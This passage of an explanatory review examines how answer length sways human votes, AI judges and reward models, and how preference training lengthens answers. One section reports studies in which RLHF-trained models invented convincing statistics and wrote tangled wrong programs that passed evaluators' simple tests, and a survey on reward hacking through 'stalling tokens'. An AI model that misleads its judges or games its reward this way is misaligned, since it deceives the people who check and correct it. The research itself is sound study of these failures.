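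The coefficients for formatting were much smaller, at 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. Controlling for both length and formatting moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The method has known weaknesses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests the assumption that a single score can describe each model and cites evidence that Arena's votes violate it. Length may also affect votes through waiting time, since a long answer can take longer to appear. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival ranking, controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

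### Later estimates

In April 2025 the site repeated its analysis with two additions, the number of emoji and the tone of each answer. The length coefficient hardly changed, at 0.238 according to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

Two smaller arenas used the same kind of regression. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web before answering. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) held two rounds of voting in October 2026, in which people at a conference and online compared models that AI agents had trained. The last column of the table assumes two equally strong models and a length difference of one standard deviation.

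| | Length coefficient | Longer answer would win |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | 0.249 | 56% |
| Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | 0.238 | 56% |
| Search Arena, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | 0.156 | 54% |
| RSI Arena, first round | 0.169 | 54% |
| RSI Arena, second round | 0.394 | 60% |

These figures are only roughly comparable, because each dataset has its own standard deviation and the analyses control for different features. The two RSI Arena figures are based on 795 and 1,096 votes, with 95% intervals of −0.04 to 0.37 and 0.24 to 0.56. Both intervals include the 2024 value, so there is no clear evidence that voters' preference for length has changed.

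In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, compared with 54% in the table. The 72% is a raw figure that includes pairs differing in length by much more than one standard deviation. It also reflects the effects of lists and bold text, which had larger coefficients than length in that round, and any tendency of the stronger models to write more.

### What the longer answer may contain

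The regression gives every model its own strength score, so a model that is both better and wordier than its rivals doesn't create a length coefficient by itself. The coefficient comes mainly from questions where a model's answer was longer or shorter than usual relative to its opponent's. But the longer answer to those questions may also have been the better one. For example, LMSYS notes that step-by-step working can make an answer longer and more accurate.

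If so, controlling for length removes some quality too. The adjusted ranking estimates how people would vote if the two answers were equally long, but it doesn't show what the longer answer would have to leave out. In Huang and colleagues' first round, Nvidia's own model scored 21 points above the best agent-trained one in people's votes before the adjustment and 1 point above it afterwards. Nvidia's model may have won votes with wordiness and formatting alone, or with useful material that made its answers longer.

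In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people mostly preferred the shorter of two rewritten answers. This gives some reason to suspect that Arena's voters like what longer answers usually contain, rather than the length itself.

French votes show how tangled these features are. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and controlled for 13 features at once. An answer that was one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would give it 52% of the votes between equal models. More bold text went with 11.0% higher odds and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8%. The length coefficient was considerably larger before the researchers added the language features, which overlap with it. (They standardised the plain difference in tokens instead of the relative one, so their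 figure doesn't belong in the table above.)

The vocabulary measure was the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch. Padding that repeats a point would lower that share, so a preference for varied vocabulary might count against that kind of padding.

Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking agreed better with independent tests of ability than the unadjusted one. They recommend publishing both.

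Length adjustment has a clearer benefit for automatic judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects the preferences of a language model judge by predicting what they would be if the two answers had the same length. The correction raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had favoured length more than human voters did.

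### Citations and factual questions

The Search Arena length coefficient for factual lookups was less than half the coefficient for all questions. Someone who wants a date or a name has little use for a long answer, and Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users prefer shorter answers to such questions than to others. The coefficient was still positive and statistically significant, so voters leaned towards the longer answer even for these questions. Factual lookups made up 19.3% of the prompts. Most of the others asked for work such as analysis, recommendations or creative writing, where a reader can reasonably want more text.

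Voters also favoured answers with more citations, with a coefficient of 0.209. To test whether relevance mattered, the researchers had a language model compare the claims in about 800 conversations with the web pages cited for them. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for the number that were irrelevant. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

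Many voters may never have opened the links, since most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment did not. Longer answers also have room for more citations of both kinds, so the preference for length may explain part of this result. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. For that reason, the site went back to the unadjusted method for its search ranking in August 2025.

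### Paid judges in ten Indian languages

People who vote in arenas choose to take part and write their own questions. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) instead paid native speakers of ten Indian languages to compare 30 models' answers to fixed questions, 20 per language, on health, finance and local culture. Three people judged each of 21,690 pairs of answers.

The judges slightly preferred the longer answer. This preference grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. Some of the experiments showed a similar levelling off, but here the cause may be poor answer quality. Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words and suspect that the longest ones contained gibberish, because the models were weak in these languages, so the judges may have rejected those answers for being bad rather than long. The figures are also plain win rates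 with no adjustment for each model's strength, so part of the preference for longer answers could come from better models writing more.

### What users do after an answer

Conversation logs are closer to ordinary use than votes are, because users typically see one answer and continue the conversation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, and WildChat, whose users agreed to have their ChatGPT conversations recorded.

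A language model sorted the users' replies. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or proposing a different one, and *accepting* meant continuing without doing either. The researchers set aside a quarter of the replies because they didn't respond to a checkable claim. Of the rest, 28.7% were checks or challenges. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels, but the researchers didn't measure how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

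Biswas and Lin used length only as a control variable and don't report its coefficient, but they do report how well they could predict the type of reply. Using the topic, the model and features of the answer such as hedging, they reached an average AUC of 0.615. Adding the answer's length and whether any text had been cut off raised it to 0.621, so length improved the prediction very little. Length could still be related to scrutiny, since the topic and the model partly predict how long an answer will be.

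The findings don't suggest that other kinds of detail put users at ease. Of the answers, 31.9% appealed to an outside authority such as research or experts, and 1.33% included a web address. After an appeal to authority, users were about 18% more likely to check the answer and about 7% more likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. They also checked and challenged answers with a web address more often. When an answer came with a reasoning trace, challenges were 50% more likely relative to acceptance in ShareChat, but 14% less likely in WildChat.

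These findings don't show that citing authorities makes people suspicious, because models may cite them more often on disputed questions, which users would have challenged anyway. The researchers also excluded answers that got no reply, so the data omit the most satisfied and most disappointed users if they left without responding. If explanations lead to fewer follow-up questions in real conversations, as they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment, it's impossible to tell from a transcript whether people believed the answer or just had what they needed.

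### Belief or satisfaction

A vote can reflect whether an answer seems right and how well it serves the voter. Only the second matters for a poem, while both matter for a factual question, but a voter who doesn't know the correct answer can judge how well a response serves them much more easily than whether it is right.

Several results suggest that votes measure satisfaction, which depends only partly on whether voters believe an answer is correct. Watts and colleagues' judges still picked a winner 53% of the time when they had marked both answers as containing made-up content. In Huang and colleagues' first round, the model with the best score on a maths competition came eighth of ten in the votes. Votes are still related to ability, though. The correlation between the models' ratings and their progress on 12 benchmarks was 0.73. Miroyan and colleagues say they don't treat the preferred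 answer as the correct one. Three experts who judged 100 of that study's pairs agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

The length coefficient therefore doesn't measure how much length raises reader confidence. A voter may find two answers equally believable and choose the one that covers more of the question, and seeing them side by side makes differences in coverage easier to notice. Preference training data that includes such votes is ambiguous in the same way.

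Programming is a good subject for separating the two, because specialists can check the answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. An audit by specialists measures how often such answers contain errors, while a user study measures which answers programmers prefer and which errors they miss. A high error rate in the audit wouldn't show that readers were fooled. A preference for thorough answers wouldn't show it either, unless the same readers had also judged whether those answers were correct.

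A chatbot arena could use questions with known answers and ask visitors, before they vote, how likely each answer is to be right. If longer answers won more votes but were not rated more likely to be right, voters would be rewarding coverage or presentation. If the ratings also rose with length, for both right and wrong answers, the votes would partly reflect a greater willingness to believe longer answers, as Steyvers and colleagues found in their experiments.

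## How preference training rewards longer answers

Developers use judgements like the arena votes both to rank models and to train them. Someone who picks the longer of two answers may just want more detail, but training on such choices can lengthen the model's answers for everyone, including people who take length as a sign that an answer is right.

### How a small preference can grow

In RLHF, a reward model learns from the judges' choices, or labels, and gives each response y a score, R(y). The Bradley–Terry model, which Arena uses for its rankings, converts the scores of two responses into the probability that a judge will prefer the first:

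$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{R(y_1)}}{e^{R(y_1)} + e^{R(y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

Preference labels show which response won but not why. If judges prefer complete answers, and complete answers tend to be longer, a reward model that counts words may fit the labels about as well as one that checks for completeness. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that collecting more preference data doesn't remove this ambiguity.

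Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the cart question, one of 40 words and one of 140. It gives the content of the short answer 1.0 and the content of the long one 0.9, because the long one digresses to define a vector. But it has also learned to add 0.2 points for every 100 words. The totals are 1.08 for the short answer and 1.18 for the long one, so the long answer ranks higher.

The next step can turn this narrow win into a large change in behaviour. Developers typically train the language model for a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In theory, the best result is to write each response with probability

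$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing it and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that the starting model writes each answer half the time. It uses β = 0.04, the standard setting of Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF.

| | Short answer's score | Long answer's score | Judges predicted to prefer the long answer | Long answers after training |
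|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 47.5% | 8% |
| Content plus 0.2 per 100 words | 1.08 | 1.18 | 52.5% | 92% |

The length term changes the predicted judgements by only 5 percentage points but the model's behaviour by 84. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and a real model can write far more than two answers, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate the likely size of the effect. The result also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling them all would leave the same answer in front but raise its probability from 92% to 99%.

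### Longer responses in the training data

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) examined 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were generally longer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to people's liking for detail, but people didn't supply all the labels. In one dataset, the chosen responses are replacements written by GPT-4, and in another, a reward model judged the responses. Two of the other datasets are versions of the same data, so the 14 aren't independent.

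A longer response may also be better. Hu and colleagues propose that the quality a judge sees in a response has two parts. *Desirability* covers features that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate using entropy, a measure that is low for repetitive or predictable text. On this account, length helps a response win a comparison mainly by adding information.

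To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4 answer 805 prompts in different styles. A GPT-4 judge then compared each answer with GPT-4's ordinary one, so a win rate of 50% would mean no preference. Pasting the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers that were deliberately illogical, biased or toxic also lost heavily, although they had similar information mass to the ordinary answers.

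When the researchers asked only for more or less detail, both the GPT-4 judge and the human participants preferred the detailed answers to the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones to the concise ones. The 25 participants, all professionals or researchers in the tech industry, chose the detailed answers over the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, but the concise ones only 10.8% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges tended to prefer the shorter version, but they were comparing rewritten answers, and the questions were one sentence long, so they may have needed less detail.

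Even the GPT-4 judge favored longer answers only up to a point. As the average answer length rose from 146 to 708 words, the win rate rose from 20.7% to 71.2%, but at 913 words it fell to 67.0%.

Hu and colleagues' account implies that an invented statistic adds to an answer's information mass, and lowers its desirability only if the judge realises that the statistic is false. A judge who doesn't know the subject would therefore tend to reward the invention as extra information.

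AI systems can replace human judges at much lower cost, about a fifteenth as much per comparison by one estimate in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023). That study compared GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with people who had judged pairs of conversations in an Anthropic dataset. The people tended to choose the longer response, and the models mostly agreed when they did. When the people chose the shorter response, the models often still chose the longer one.

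Saito and colleagues measure verbosity bias as the difference between two rates of disagreement:

$$P(\text{model disagrees} \mid \text{person chose shorter}) - P(\text{model disagrees} \mid \text{person chose longer})$$

GPT-4 disagreed with people 32.8 percentage points more often when they had chosen the shorter response than when they had chosen the longer one. For GPT-3.5, the difference was 42.8 points.

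Some of this gap could arise without any bias in the model. Suppose the longer response really is better in 60% of pairs and people mislabel a random 20% of them. A judge that always picked the better response would score 0.13, because mistakes would make up a larger share of the labels favouring the shorter response than of those favouring the longer one. The measured values are well above that, so GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 probably favoured length more than people did, though the difference may be smaller than measured. The measure also does not detect any length bias that the models share with people.

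### What reward models learn from it

A mild preference for length in the labels can become a strong one in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues used three datasets. In WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, the preferred response was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs. The figure was 59.6% in Stack, which contains answers to technical questions with upvotes as labels, and 63.1% in RLCD, which contains dialogues in which a model was asked to write both the preferred and the rejected responses.

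If a reward model used only length, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that it would score WebGPT's longer responses only 0.23 points higher than the shorter ones, close to the length term in the cart example. But when the researchers scored sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The reward models probably learned to favor longer responses because length is easier to learn than quality. In most training pairs, they gave both responses nearly the same score. Their confident predictions mostly followed the rule that longer is better, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the judge had preferred the shorter response. The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of labels correctly, not much better than the 55.7% from always choosing the longer response.

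Other reward models of the time had similar preferences. All ten that Hu and colleagues tested gave their highest average score to GPT-4's detailed answers and their lowest to its concise ones. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting suggests that such comparisons overstate the effect of length itself, because detailed answers differ from concise ones in more than length.

By 2026, some reward models had the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct solution (171 words on average), a more verbose version of it (477 words) and an incorrect solution (184 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

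The oldest of the five reward models, based on a 2021 language model called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the two solutions were of similar length. When the correct solution was verbose, the model usually scored it higher, but apparently because it was longer rather than because it was correct.

Several of the newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was verbose, and sometimes scored it below a concise wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they may have overcorrected. The lower scores for verbose solutions could also be partly justified, since a small model can introduce mistakes when it expands a solution.

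Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model, which represents each response as a long list of numbers, h, before computing the score. They average these lists for the verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for the concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity. The correction then removes the part of each response that lies along it:

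$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This narrowed the gap between verbose and concise solutions, whichever kind the reward model had favored, without making it worse at judging the concise ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. On the same test, the DeBERTa model's correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

The direction of a length bias can also depend on how researchers measure it. One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, penalised verbose maths solutions, but its rewards had a correlation of +0.27 with response length on RewardBench2. That test covers many kinds of prompt, some of which need longer responses, so the positive correlation may not be a bias.

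### How much longer training makes the answers

Singhal and colleagues trained versions of Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on each of their three datasets. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Answers became longer and received higher rewards in all three cases.

To see how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band has to come from something other than length. They also trained the models with a reward that ignored content completely:

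$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, and the reward is highest when the response is exactly that long. The last two rows of the table show how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
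| Share of the reward gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 98% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because few of its responses before and after training had similar lengths. The share was 85% with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer. The figure for Stack may be lower because its responses were already close to the maximum length before training.

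The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets, so a reward based on human or synthetic preferences can be hard to distinguish from a word count by this kind of test. However, AI judges decided the win rates, and the researchers warn that those judges may favour length themselves, so the result doesn't show that people would have liked both sets of answers equally.

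Training with a length-only reward also raised the win rate in a way that length alone doesn't explain. The longest of eight responses from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. After the training, answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drift discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. A reward for length can therefore produce more content, but win rates don't measure whether that content is accurate.

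A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after DPO. Its answers became 39% to 45% longer. Its win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers rose by 4.7 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on model size. Against GPT-4 answers of similar length, it rose by 3.2 to 7.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching for length, in contrast to Singhal and colleagues' results on WebGPT.

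Those experiments are now two or three years old. Some newer reward models are less biased toward verbose answers, so training against them may lengthen answers less. Lamparth and colleagues used one of these, Skywork-Llama-8B, to train a small Llama 3.2 model. When they trained it without a length penalty, its stated confidence and its accuracy on trivia questions did not change.

This experiment didn't directly replicate Singhal and colleagues' work, and it can't show how much preference training now lengthens answers. Meta had already put the starting model through preference training, so its answers may have become longer before the experiment began.

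Lamparth and colleagues also tried penalising length, which shortened the answers but made them more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. One possible reason is that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. All five that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". A length penalty further rewards leaving such phrases out.

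### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

Longer answers would be less of a problem if people could still judge them as well as before. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people evaluate a model's outputs from before and after training. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each output against the passage. In the other, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

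For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| | People's error rate before | After | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
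|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, Arena reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. In the first row, people's judgements after training were less accurate than a coin toss. Approval of all outputs in that condition rose by only 6 percentage points, while approval of wrong ones rose by 24, so people probably approved fewer of the right ones. A shift in acceptance like Ann's would have raised approval of both right and wrong outputs, but here people also seem to have become worse at telling them apart.

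Wen and colleagues looked at why the outputs had become more convincing. Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by arguing for one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, it argued consistently for its choice, picked fragments of the passage that supported it and invented more believable evidence. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented economic statistics. An evaluator approved the answer, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

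The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read than the starting model's because they had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. They also tended to pass the tests that evaluators wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test.

These results don't show how much length contributed to persuasion, because the two models' outputs also differ in consistency, evidence and style, and the main analysis doesn't match them for length. Kim and colleagues' participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so removing contradictions could make arguments more persuasive without making them longer. To measure the effect of length, researchers would have to shorten the trained model's arguments or lengthen the starting model's, and show both versions to new evaluators.

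A later reanalysis raises a more basic doubt about whether ordinary training would have produced these models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained had little chance of finding the right answer. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could judge an argument only by how good it sounded.

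Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that used the Arena reward model. With the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

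The rerun covered only one of the three conditions and had no human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' figures still describe how people judged those outputs, but they are weak evidence that RLHF makes models more misleading when the models and the judges have the information they need. The programming experiment had a similar but milder flaw, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Its outputs also couldn't exceed 384 tokens, so length is unlikely to have caused much of the effect.

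Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, because human judges can't check everything either. Cutting the passages so severely is hard to defend that way, since a chatbot can normally read the text a user gives it. The argument is more reasonable for the reward model. People who label answers on subjects they don't know can judge little beyond how convincing each answer sounds, so a reward model trained on their labels will mostly learn to favor answers that sound convincing.

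### Length from training on checkable tasks

Reasoning models also go through a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. Nobody judges the text, so a preference for detail can't explain why outputs get longer. Training can still favour longer outputs if working through more steps helps the model reach the right answer.

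The training calculation can also favour length by accident. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same problem, and each gets a positive or negative score depending on how it compares with the others. The original version of GRPO divides this score by the number of tokens in the response. A wrong response with a score of −1 receives −0.005 per token if it has 200 tokens but only −0.0025 if it has 400, so training discourages each token of the longer response half as strongly. Among right responses, the division favours shorter ones, because a positive score is larger per token when there are fewer tokens.

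The available measurements fit this pattern, but the effect is small. *R²PO* (2026) reports the average length of answers to 100 school maths problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. Wrong answers were already a third longer before this training, probably mostly because of harder problems and false starts, so GRPO widened the gap only slightly.

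Knowing the training algorithm isn't enough to determine why answers grew longer. Lamparth and colleagues also used GRPO, but with a reward model trained on preferences instead of a program that checks answers. If answers grow longer in this kind of training, the cause could be the reward model, GRPO's calculation or both.

Reward models that score each step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, can also reintroduce a preference for length. *CoLD* (2025) describes a length bias in these models, which give higher scores to steps with redundant phrasing and wordy transitions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes ordinary verbosity from "stalling tokens", a newer form of the problem in reasoning models. According to the survey, stalling tokens are especially likely when the reward model favours dense logical steps. In such cases, part of the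 reward still depends on how the text reads, even though the task has a checkable answer.

Preference training and training on checkable tasks should affect length differently. Judges in preference training usually compare the replies that users will see, so a preference for detail should lengthen both right and wrong replies. Training on checkable tasks should mainly affect the reasoning trace, and the GRPO calculation should lengthen it most when the answer is wrong. A developer could separate the two effects by measuring the length of replies and traces before and after each stage of training, separately for right and wrong answers.

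## Whether readers' taste for length reinforces itself

Preference training can turn a mild liking for detail into much longer answers. If readers' taste stays the same, later models trained in the same way end up writing answers of about the same length. The taste would reinforce itself if getting used to longer answers made people trust or prefer length more than before. Their next choices would then reward length more strongly, and the next model would write even longer answers.

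### The links a loop needs

| Link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers raise readers' confidence | Experiments that vary length at random | Good for the first few dozen words, weak beyond that |
| Confidence makes readers prefer an answer | Votes and ratings that mix belief with satisfaction | Plausible, but apparently unmeasured when only length varies |
| Preferences make trained answers longer | Training runs | Good, though the size varies widely |
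| Exposure to long answers sustains or strengthens the response to length | Studies of repeated chatbot use that didn't vary length | Apparently unmeasured |

Training still lengthens answers in some recent work. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a set of test prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a model without a length penalty, its average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, but they capped responses at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for growth.

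Public votes feed into this kind of training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on the model of that name, describes a reward model trained partly on votes cast on Arena.

It is less clear that people prefer an answer because they are confident in it, since votes also reflect satisfaction. If reading long answers made people want more of them, a taste for detail could reinforce itself without anyone becoming more confident.

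The evidence on exposure is indirect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their ratings of its competence and usefulness each rose by about 0.14 points a day, whether or not the chatbot used personal information. They also became slightly more willing to take its advice. The researchers didn't vary answer length, so we can't tell whether long answers had more influence by the fifth day. If people came to trust all answers a little more, regardless of length, they might still choose between a long answer and a short one as they did before.

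*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, reports that people's requests become more alike over time and that their early conversations are closely associated with their later behaviour. Someone whose first answers were long might keep writing requests that get long answers. But logs can't show that the early answers caused the later habits, and a habit of writing such requests is different from a tendency to believe the answers.

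Exposure to long answers could also weaken readers' response to length. Readers who treat length as evidence will probably stop using it once every answer is long, and others may get tired of scrolling.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose that a model would write L₀ words on average if nobody cared about length. After t rounds of training, each followed by a period of use, the average is L_t, and

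$$L_{t+1} = L_0 + (1-k)\,\bigl[\,p + g\,(L_t - L_0)\,\bigr]$$

Here p is the number of words that readers' original taste adds. The gain, g, is how many words the next round adds for each extra word readers are used to. The brake, k, is the share of this growth that the developer's corrections remove. If the effect runs only one way, g is zero. Because g depends on every link, it is also zero if exposure doesn't affect readers, however strongly length raises their confidence.

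When (1−k)g is between −1 and 1, the average settles at

$$L_0 + \frac{(1-k)\,p}{1-(1-k)\,g}$$

When (1−k)g is above 1, each round adds more words than the one before. The table uses invented numbers for illustration, with L₀ set to 200 words and p to 40.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers don't change (g = 0) | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
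| Readers tire of length (g = −0.5) | 240 | 220 | 230 | 227 | 227 |
| Weak loop (g = 0.5) | 240 | 260 | 270 | 280 | 280 |
| Strong loop (g = 1.2) | 240 | 288 | 346 | 1,238 | Never |
| Strong loop, weak brake (k = 0.25) | 230 | 257 | 281 | 395 | 500 |
| Strong loop, strong brake (k = 0.5) | 220 | 232 | 239 | 250 | 250 |

Even a gain below one matters, since a gain of 0.5 doubles the effect of readers' original taste, from 40 words to 80. A gain above one probably couldn't last, because the effect of length on readers seems to level off in experiments. The gain should therefore fall as answers get longer.

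Length can also keep rising without a feedback loop. The formula assumes that each new model starts from scratch. If developers instead start from the previous model, and readers always favour the slightly longer of two answers, an unchanged taste could add words in every round. Training on text from earlier models, or on labels from AI judges, could also pass on a preference for length without involving readers.

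### Correcting the reward model

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step correction. The first step is to train an ordinary reward model on pairs of responses and let it develop a length bias. The second is to train a much smaller model to predict the reward from response length alone. This smaller model can fit a curve as well as a straight line, and the reward it predicted rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened.

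In the last step, they retrain the reward model to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\bigr) + \bigl|\rho(r, \hat r)\bigr|$$

The first term is small when the preferred response, y_w, scores well above the rejected one, y_l. The function σ turns the difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability. The second term is the strength of the correlation between the rewards, r, and the small model's predictions from length, r̂. The researchers alternate between the two models every eight training steps so that the small model can detect any remaining link between reward and length.

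The researchers then used each reward model to label pairs of responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B on those labels with DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's answers from before and after DPO.

| | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with people who preferred the longer response | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| Agreed with people who preferred the shorter response | 56.9% | 65.7% |
| Agreed with people overall | 70.1% | 69.8% |
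| Average answer after DPO | 1,089 characters | 757 characters |
| Win rate after DPO | 61.7% | 67.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate after DPO | 58.6% | 62.2% |

The corrected reward model did worse where length had been a useful shortcut and better where it had been misleading. The trained model's answers were 30% shorter, and GPT-4 preferred them more often. Zhao and colleagues question whether human preferences are independent of length, since people often want detail. Forcing the correlation with length towards zero could therefore remove a genuine preference.

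Some newer reward models may already penalise length too much. Fein and colleagues found some that did worse when the correct maths solution was verbose.

A length correction can also look successful when researchers measure its effect across prompts instead of within them. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that subtracts from each response's reward the amount expected for its length. Across all responses in one test, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But preference training compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In three of the five reward models, a preference for longer responses had become a preference for shorter ones. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported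 enough evidence to show that its method had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature.

### Other brakes

Developers can balance the training data instead. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) did this for the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. They grouped pairs of responses by how much they differed in length, then balanced each group so that the longer response won as often as it lost. Answers from the larger of their two models still grew from 306 tokens to 380 with PPO and 411 with DPO. The smaller model's answers shrank from 255 tokens to 237 with PPO but grew to 428 with DPO. Without a matching run on unbalanced data, we can't tell how much growth the balancing prevented.

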